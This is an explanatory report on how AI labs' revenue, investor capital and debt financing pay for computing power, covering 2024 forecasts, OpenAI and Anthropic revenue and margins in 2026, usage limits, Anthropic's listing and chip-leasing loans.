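# How AI revenue and investment fund the growth of computing power

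## The claim that AI acceleration runs through the economy

Companies that build AI models sell access to them and spend the revenue, along with large sums from investors, on chips and data centers. In one account of why AI progress might accelerate, the added computing power yields better models, which bring in more revenue and so pay for a larger round of building. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, summarizes the cycle as "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI" and calls it the compute feedback loop. "Revenue loop" is a more exact name, because several feedback loops in AI involve computing power and only this one depends on customers.

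The claim is that a dollar invested in AI returns more than a dollar to reinvest, and soon enough to make AI capabilities advance faster than they otherwise would. This is stronger than saying that AI companies reinvest, as growing businesses generally do. The claim depends on four links: deployed models have to bring in revenue, revenue has to bring in capital, capital has to buy compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), and compute has to produce better models. Any one of these links can be weak while the others hold.

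### One dollar around the loop

When a software company pays a dollar to have an AI model fix a fault in its code, part of that dollar covers inference, which means running the finished model for a user. The developer paid for training, which means building the model, months earlier. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, though people dispute which costs to count. At a 70% margin, 30 cents of the dollar go to running the chips, and 70 cents remain for salaries, research and the next training run.

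Most published figures for this income are run rates, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, the run rate is well above the revenue received over the past year. If the run rate grows by a constant percentage each month from $1 billion to $9 billion over a year, as Anthropic's roughly did in 2025 by You and Bye's account, the company takes in less than $4 billion that year.

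Wiblin describes two ways that revenue helps fund an AI developer. Gross profit lets the developer cover part of the fixed cost of research and training without going back to investors, and fast revenue growth keeps investors putting money in. Suppose a one-dollar sale yields seventy cents of gross profit and persuades investors to add $1.30, so that two dollars are available. The developer here is a frontier lab, one of the few organisations that train the most capable models, and it would probably spend much of the money renting machines from a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, that own most AI data centers. They buy the machines through capital expenditure, which is spending on things that last for years, such as chips, servers and buildings.

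In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that Nvidia's chips make up around half the cost of a large cluster. The rest goes on the site, power, cooling, networking and upkeep. Analysts measure computing capacity in operations per second, in the gigawatts of power that a data center draws, or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak speed. Aschenbrenner uses a working figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling, so a million of them need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

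The owner of the new chips can use them to train a model or to serve customers. Training depends on effective compute, which the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* defines as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, as does software that needs half the calculation for the same result. Doing both quadruples it. The owner then sells the better model, and the software company that once paid a dollar for a repair might pay five dollars for a whole feature.

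In practice, investment comes before revenue. Data centers take a long time to plan and build, so investors pay for chips based on sales they expect later. Aschenbrenner calls the boom "investment-led" for this reason, and expects investment to outpace revenue for as long as each round of spending keeps paying off. On this view, later revenue shows whether the investment was sound. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which puts the loop into equations, also shows heavy investment well before AI produces much of value.

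### Research automation, the rival engine

AI could also speed up its own development without revenue from the wider economy. If AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, each improvement directly helps to produce the next. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the main reason to take research automation seriously in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He concluded that software would lead, because better software can run immediately on every chip its owner already has, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, models research automation and the investment loop together.

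The difference matters because the revenue loop is hard to hide. Its customers come from across the economy, the press reports its revenues, and it cannot run for long without new buildings, chip factories and power plants. A government that wanted to monitor or slow it would know where to look. Research automation could happen inside a handful of companies, on chips they already have, and construction schedules would not limit its pace. Outsiders might learn of it only when a much stronger system appeared.

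The same products can both earn revenue and speed up AI research, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data. Wiblin points out that the labs concentrate on coding partly because programmers' high pay makes for a large market, and partly because coding skill helps to automate AI research. Anthropic says its Claude models now write 80% of the company's code. But Wiblin cautions that coding is only one part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of staff time.

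### Early versions of the argument

The economic argument predates the revenue. In *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up an old dispute about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work that people do, would arrive. One side expected a breakthrough inside a small group, a "fast takeoff", and the other expected a continuous acceleration across the world. Christiano argued for the gradual version and proposed a test. If he was right, world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year.

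Part of Christiano's case concerns investors. His essay is quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers it passage by passage. Christiano argues that if someone can raise a sum X to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise half of X for a system that could "merely radically transform the world", and to collect "6 months of absurd profits". The argument assumes that a slightly worse version of any system is possible sooner and that it is nearly as useful. If both premises hold, AI will not jump from unprofitable to overwhelming, because investors will already have funded the systems in between. The passage does not describe the full loop, in which profits from the weaker system pay for the stronger system's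 chips, but it does support the loop's first requirement, that weaker systems are worth buying.

Yudkowsky attacked the second premise. He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas might not have even 10% of the effect. A nuclear pile dies down if its neutrons multiply by a factor of 0.999 but runs away at 1.001, and he expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold. He also expected law and bureaucracy to keep weaker systems out of most of the economy. Systems well short of AGI have since found customers and investors on an enormous scale, which favours Christiano on the narrower question of whether weaker systems would find a market. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who allowed that forerunners might make "a bunch of money" for a while but denied that this would prevent an abrupt finish. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's own test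 is still open.

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had cost perhaps $50 million to $100 million to train, and that year Patel asked Shulman how anyone could scale that up ten thousand times without spending trillions. Shulman proposed taking one step at a time and asking whether the revenue expected from the next step justified its cost and risk. He said a billion dollars was easy to justify, since one percentage point of the search market was worth about that much to Google or Microsoft. Tens of billions matched what large technology companies already spent on research and development in a year, and a hundred billion matched several years of it. Existing factories could supply the chips for a hundred billion dollars of spending by switching from other products. A trillion would require new factories, which can take many years to build, but very high AI revenue would make it worth paying ten times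 the usual price to get them sooner. Shulman put the world's wage bill, the far end of this scale, at $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year.

That willingness to pay comes from comparing a chip's cost with what it could earn. A chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. If a future one could run an AI as good as the best software engineers, who earn millions, and keep it working about four times as many hours, it might bring in close to $10 million a year, and so, in Shulman's words, it "pays for itself almost instantly". At a more ordinary wage of $100 an hour, it would earn back its cost in a few weeks. Both estimates assume that AI work would still be paid at human wages as the supply of it multiplies. Competition would surely push the price down, but a chip lasts several years, so the price could fall a long way and the chip would still earn back its cost.

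Patel described the loop explicitly while restating the point for listeners. If GPT-4 costs $100 million to train and earns $500 million, $400 million is left for the next model, which earns perhaps $4 billion, and so on. The example leaves out the cost of inference. At the margins Wiblin reports for Anthropic, $500 million of sales would leave between $190 million and $350 million before training costs, so sales would still help fund the next model, but with less money than in Patel's example.

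Shulman also explained how the acceleration could stall. Money and talent can move into AI from the rest of the economy only once. If spending reached about $100 billion and the resulting systems still could not do much of the skilled work that goes into AI, further growth would depend on the slow growth of population and economic output. Shulman therefore thought advanced AI was much more likely to arrive in the following ten years than in any later decade.

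### The 2024 forecast and the figures for 2026

Aschenbrenner put dates and dollar amounts on the idea. OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. By extending that pace, he estimated that one big technology company could reach a $100 billion run rate from AI around the middle of 2026. If a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, that product alone would bring in about $140 billion a year. Each of the large companies would then put hundreds of billions of dollars into further expansion. The schedule below is from June 2024, and Aschenbrenner offered it as rough arithmetic.

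| Year | Largest training cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost of that cluster | Power of that cluster | World AI investment in the year | AI power as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 GW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
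| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was close, but it took two companies to reach the figure he had forecast for a single large company. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share. The extrapolation of OpenAI's revenue was less accurate. Doubling every six months from $2 billion would have taken it to $64 billion by August 2026, but it was a little over $40 billion. The combined total still reached the forecast because Anthropic, which the extrapolation did not include, grew much faster than OpenAI.

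Investment ran slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's schedule. Wiblin's rough figure for AI capital expenditure in 2026 is $600 billion, equal to two doublings from $150 billion, while Aschenbrenner forecast $500 billion. Aschenbrenner's argument that American natural gas could power the largest clusters, regardless of technology companies' climate pledges, also looks good so far. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site. Aschenbrenner also wanted the clusters kept out of the Gulf monarchies, but by Dubach's account a site in the United Arab Emirates with a planned capacity of five gigawatts was under construction.

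The rows for 2028 and 2030 are a much harder test. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that the chips for 2028 would take about as many advanced wafers as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced wafers, could produce in 2024, and that the chips for 2030 would take four times as many. Customer spending would also have to keep pace. Wiblin estimates that data centers costing $600 billion a year need about $600 billion in annual revenue to give investors a good return, because chips wear out. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined annual revenue run rate of a little over $200 billion by December.

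## How deployed models earn revenue

Whether sales reach that level depends on who pays for AI models, what they buy, and how much of the money remains after the lab has paid for its chips. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to infer this from leaks and company announcements. On October 26, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, and a week later it added third-quarter results. OpenAI has not yet made a public filing, but the press has obtained its 2025 accounts.

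### What the labs sell

Labs charge for their models by the month or by the amount of use. A subscriber pays a flat fee, often $20 a month, to use the model up to a limit. Customers billed by use, usually businesses, pay for every token (a fragment of text a few letters long) that the model reads or writes.

ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Most users pay nothing. ChatGPT already had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). OpenAI now also sells advertising, at a run rate of $3 billion, or about 6% of its total run rate.

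Anthropic depends much more on metered use by businesses. These fees made up $13.1 billion, or about 80%, of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Much of the demand comes from coding agents, in which a model reads code, edits it, runs tests and tries again until the job is finished. One job can use many times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes Anthropic's rise to its coding agent, Claude Code, and to Claude Cowork, which applies the same approach to office work.

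Customers can buy access to a lab's models through a cloud company instead of directly from the lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, and more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these sales, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The cloud company keeps part of the price.

By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought it more than $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A year earlier, only 950 had passed $100,000, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Kahn notes that these customers' contracts often let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. At the end of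 June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue it had yet to earn, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

### From chip time to gross margin

In a hypothetical example, a lab rents a chip for $3 an hour and uses it for inference, producing up to $10 worth of tokens in that hour. If customers buy all of them, the lab keeps $7, a gross margin of 70%. If customers buy only half, revenue falls to $5 and the margin to 40%. Software that doubled the chip's token output would raise revenue to $20 and the margin to 85%, provided that customers bought all the extra tokens and the price per token stayed the same.

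Keeping chips busy is hard because demand peaks while people are awake and falls while they sleep. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim contrasts these peaks with training, which runs continuously. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. The same chips can then serve customers at busy times and be used for research when demand falls.

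Flat subscriptions carry a different risk, which is that a $20 subscriber can easily use more than $20 of compute. Heim points out that a heavy user of ordinary office software costs Google little more than a light one, whereas someone who uses an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Metered customers pay in proportion to what they use, so Anthropic faces less of this problem than a company that sells mainly subscriptions.

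### The revenue record

You and Bye put the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. The total tripled in 2024, rose 4.7-fold in 2025, and grew in 2026 up to August at a pace equal to a 7.5-fold rise over a full year. You and Bye know of hardly any technology company that has doubled its sales in a year after they passed $1 billion.

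They also saw hints that growth was slowing within 2026, and later figures confirm this for both companies. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, after growing 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Four quarters at 47% would still multiply revenue by 4.6, about the same as the two labs' combined growth in 2025.

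OpenAI slowed more abruptly. It ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations, according to anonymous sources cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. According to Huxiu, the company had expected in October to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Two flat months are a short record, and they followed a quarter in which sales grew by nearly half. Still, the July projection of a combined $200 billion by December now looks too high, because with OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need $150 billion, more than twice its third-quarter pace.

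The gap between run rate and booked revenue, the sales a company records in its accounts, is large. OpenAI booked $13.07 billion in 2025, but its run rate had reached about $21 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion and ended the year with a run rate of $9 billion. Anthropic's booked revenue was higher than steady monthly growth would have produced because much of the growth came early, with the run rate already at $5 billion after seven months.

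There is also no standard way to calculate a run rate. Forlini notes that a company can extrapolate from a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI would not explain its own method. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes adding money from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's metered use from recent data. Anthropic's reported run rate of $65 billion for the end of July proved about right. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts it into about $5.4 billion a month. Booked revenue for July to September averaged $5.65 billion a month.

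Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as a sales and marketing cost, a treatment that Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes. OpenAI would record only $80. If cloud companies kept a fifth of each sale and 44% of Anthropic's sales went through them, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 9%. Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each cloud partner, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact difference. A difference of about 9% would not change the overall picture of the past two years, and Anthropic would still have more revenue than OpenAI.

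### Revenue against cost

OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* attributes these figures to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. About 9% of the revenue came from Microsoft and another investor, the Japanese group SoftBank.

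OpenAI is still losing money, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to Landymore. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. By those figures, OpenAI spent $2.35 for each dollar it earned, down from $2.60 in 2025.

Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. The table shows that ratio through 2026. It combines Rijo's quarterly figures with the half-year compute bill in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the third-quarter bill from the data provider Sacra. The first-quarter row is the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

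| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. The prospectus also lists a far larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About nine-tenths of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares rose in value with the company's valuation. The charge involved no cash and has no bearing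 on whether selling AI is profitable.

AI developers spend money on compute both to serve paying customers and to research future models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so about 60% went to research. Heim mentions a similar share for the industry. Two smaller Chinese developers, which had to publish detailed accounts for their stock market listings, spent an even larger share on research. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year.

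Anthropic's filing allows a rough update. Kahn gives the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 as $2.4 billion. That is 15% of revenue, which leaves a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If the $2.4 billion was all compute, it made up about 27% of the half-year compute bill, and the other $6.5 billion went mostly to research. (Kahn's own figure for research compute, $9.7 billion, is larger than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.)

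Serving costs had risen by only 135% in a year while revenue rose fourteenfold, so the margin a year earlier was only around 12%. Cheaper inference and busier chips, as in the example above, could have helped raise the margin, as could a shift towards customers who pay by the token.

An 85% margin is much higher than outsiders had expected. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had estimated 44% for the second quarter. Part of the difference comes from which costs Anthropic counts as serving costs. It counts the cloud companies' share of sales as marketing, and counting a hypothetical 20% cut as a serving cost instead would lower the margin to about 76%. Anthropic may also count some inference, such as its own staff's use of Claude, as research.

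Even so, none of these choices could make serving unprofitable for Anthropic. In the third quarter, its entire compute bill, including research, was 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Even if all of that counted as the cost of serving current customers, 42 cents would remain, more than any plausible payment to cloud partners. For OpenAI, the answer depends on how one accounts for the cost of serving the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. It could count as a cost of sales, which would make serving them a loss, or as an advertising expense if enough of them later subscribe.

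A lab that serves its models at a profit still has to keep funding research, because customers can leave at short notice and do so when a rival releases a better model. Some of the research budget therefore goes toward keeping existing customers, and only the rest pays for growth.

### When compute runs short

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would count faster against the limits at peak times. It also stopped some outside tools, such as the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, it had lowered the model's default thinking setting. Around the same time, OpenAI began to shut down its video generator, Sora, while its coding agent, Codex, grew to four million developers a week.

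A lab in this position has more willing buyers than it can serve. It could raise prices until demand fell to match its capacity, but Heim observes that the companies preferred to limit usage so that every customer would get some service. Either way, the capacity of its chips limits its revenue. The shortage also helps competitors. Axios reports that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

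Labs cannot avoid such shortages simply by ordering more chips, because they usually have to commit to capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, since idle capacity could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Anthropic bought cautiously, ran short, and then made up the difference at high prices. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute was about half of its third-quarter compute bill. Its willingness to pay so much suggests that each extra chip was still earning more than it cost, or that the company expected it to.

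OpenAI has argued that revenue follows compute. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published figures for both. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI converts the 2025 capacity figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

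The close match between compute and revenue has several possible explanations. Compute may have limited sales, as it did at Anthropic in the spring. Demand may also have driven compute, because a lab that expects more customers orders more chips, and investors who see rising sales pay for them. A better model can raise both figures by attracting customers and giving the company a reason to add compute. There are also only three yearly values for each figure, and any two quantities that triple every year would match equally well.

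Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic weakens the rule further. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had well under OpenAI's compute in 2025, yet by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than its compute spending. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and its annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 90 times that. Over the same period, its revenue grew more than 1,600-fold, from $41 million a year. OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn of 2026, even though it had committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, up from a little over $15 billion in 2025.

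The usage limits are better evidence that a lack of compute can hold back revenue, because customers had already paid and wanted more than the lab could supply. But this evidence covers only one company in one season. By the third quarter, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts were reducing Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second. A seller whose only problem was a shortage of chips would have little reason to cut prices, so competition had probably become a constraint too.

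### Better models or wider use

Revenue can grow because models improve, or because more people and companies find uses for existing models. Economists call the second process diffusion. It usually starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off once most of the likely users have adopted the technology.

You and Bye see both at work and treat the balance between them as the main uncertainty about future growth. They point to an earlier surge at OpenAI, which earned only $28 million in 2022, when its models were a niche product for developers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to a tripling in 2024. Coding agents may have followed the same path, becoming good enough for everyday work around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, spreading quickly, and now approaching a plateau. If so, the next surge will come only when agents cross another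 threshold, such as being able to manage large projects or do most office work. Growth could stay fast for years if there are many such thresholds and the labs cross them in quick succession.

The timing of recent sales supports the view that better models bring in more revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, helped by the popular GPT-6, then stalled as its successor, GPT-6.2, was poorly received. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models did worse than rivals' in practical use, though he also mentions claims that customers use less in summer.

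This evidence is limited because a disappointing release can send customers to a competitor without changing how much the world spends on AI. OpenAI's two flat months may reflect its place in the market more than demand. Customers switching labs is a weaker explanation for the third quarter. Both labs grew by close to half, so OpenAI did not gain much share at Anthropic's expense. Anthropic had stopped pulling ahead, which fits Mowshowitz's explanation, but the two together still grew quickly.

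Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who were already buying account for about three-quarters of current revenue, so the growth came mainly from existing customers using more. A customer might use more because it gives an unchanged tool to a hundred more programmers, or because a better model can do jobs that its predecessor could not. Telling these causes apart would require data on each model's sales, price and usage over time.

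The difference would matter most if AI capabilities stopped improving. If growth depends on better models, it would end soon afterward. If it comes mainly from diffusion, revenue would keep rising for some time, since many companies have barely begun to use the AI already available. You and Bye expect revenue to keep rising in this way at least for a while. They add that if the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities freeze then.

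You and Bye's expectation also depends on prices staying high, which is doubtful. Customers currently pay a great deal for the best models. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the leaders stopped improving, cheaper developers would catch up and compete on price, so AI use could keep spreading while revenue grew slowly or fell. The leaders might remain profitable at much lower prices by cutting research, which takes most of Anthropic's compute. But that profit would no longer speed up AI progress, because extra compute would not be producing better models.

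## How revenue and capital markets pay for compute

Sales pay for only part of the compute AI labs use. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in the third quarter of 2026, and they have to arrange next year's chips before that year's revenue comes in. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Outside investors have since supplied most of the $50 billion and are relying largely on customers that Anthropic had not yet won.

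### Where the money comes from

A lab can spend cash it has earned without convincing anyone of its prospects, but a lab running at a loss has none left to buy next year's machines.

Selling shares brings in far more. Buyers of new shares have no right to repayment and rely entirely on the company becoming more valuable. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to 董's article *标杆“芯片融资”交易* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It went public on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

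The two sales together raised more than four times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The listing alone would pay for about two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, which Epoch AI estimates at close to $40 billion a year. The $1.75 trillion valuation was about 26 times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, so most of the price reflected expected growth.

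Hyperscalers pay for much of their building from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. This cash comes from older, reliable businesses such as search advertising and online retail, and could otherwise have funded dividends or share buybacks. The rating agency Moody's puts operating cash flow after dividends at $644 billion in the year to June 2026 (界面新闻, *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移*, 2026). The total covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI chips.

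When that cash runs short, hyperscalers sell bonds. Bondholders lend to the whole company, so Alphabet would have to repay them from advertising income even if its data centers earned nothing. American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt directly in the first quarter of 2026, up from $70 billion in all of 2025, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. They have also begun to sell shares. Alphabet announced a sale of $84.75 billion in June, though FactSet (2026) notes that $40 billion of it mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards.

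Lenders can also lend against a specific set of chips or a building, with a company that owns the asset and leases it out as the borrower. The rent repays the debt, the asset serves as collateral if the rent stops, and a larger company often guarantees part of the loan. In Apollo (2026), the investment firm's announcement of one such deal, partner Jamshid Ehsani lists "contracted cash flows" among the attractions of this kind of lending. A contract specifies the amount and date of the expected revenue, but the lab still has to find the customers.

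### A $34.5 billion loan for Google's chips

That deal, from June 2026, paid for more than one gigawatt of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic wanted the chips but did not have the money to buy them, so Apollo and its partners set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one transaction. The vehicle borrows the money, buys the racks of chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. 董 reports that Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, put in $0.8 billion of equity and in effect owns the vehicle.

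Because a separate company holds the racks, the lease and the debt, each party knows exactly what it has at stake. Lenders have a claim on one stream of rent and one set of machines. Broadcom can guarantee part of the debt up to a fixed limit without borrowing the purchase price itself.

The debt comes in three classes, listed here with the terms that Epoch AI reports.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
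|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. Buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, Apollo's insurance company, because insurers like high-quality debt that matches what they will owe policyholders years from now. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They are due to lend around $24 billion by summer 2027.

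The debt falls to zero over the five years, according to 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. If the vehicle repaid it in equal yearly amounts, and the A1 notes also cost about 5.75%, Anthropic's rent would have to cover roughly $8.2 billion a year once all the racks were in place. That is nearly all of Anthropic's $9 billion annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but only about 12% of its annualized revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI notes that investors and suppliers put together much of Anthropic's financing in early 2026, before its revenue surged, so the lenders were relying on growth that had not yet happened.

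If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose Anthropic stops after two years of equal payments, when the vehicle owes about $19 billion on the A notes and $2.9 billion on the B notes. If the racks sell for $12 billion, all of it goes to the A investors, Broadcom pays them the remaining $7 billion, and the B investors get nothing. If the racks sell for $20 billion, the A investors recover everything, the B investors get $1 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing. Atlas SP loses its equity in both cases. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure is $29 billion, which shrinks as Anthropic pays rent.

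The guarantee made the loan cheaper. A2 pays 2.75 percentage points less interest than B, but A2 investors are first in line for repayment, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference. On $30 billion of guaranteed debt, the guarantee could save at most about $0.8 billion a year at first.

Before Anthropic filed for its listing, some lenders bid without being able to see its accounts, and some investors declined because the staged payments lowered their effective return, according to 张. On October 26, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone still announced a second vehicle for Anthropic, almost twice as large, with chips arriving from 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes support from Broadcom equal to the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the chips. Blackstone is the sole provider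 of the committed second-lien debt, which ranks behind the first-lien debt.

Developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic's chips, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. A company called Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the ten-year lease or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf. The Lake Mariner debt still carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

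### Hyperscalers are spending more than they bring in

Anthropic's lenders depend on Google and Broadcom for much of their protection, and the wider build-out similarly depends on the hyperscalers. From early 2023 to early 2026, the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that if those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, making the group's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) negative.

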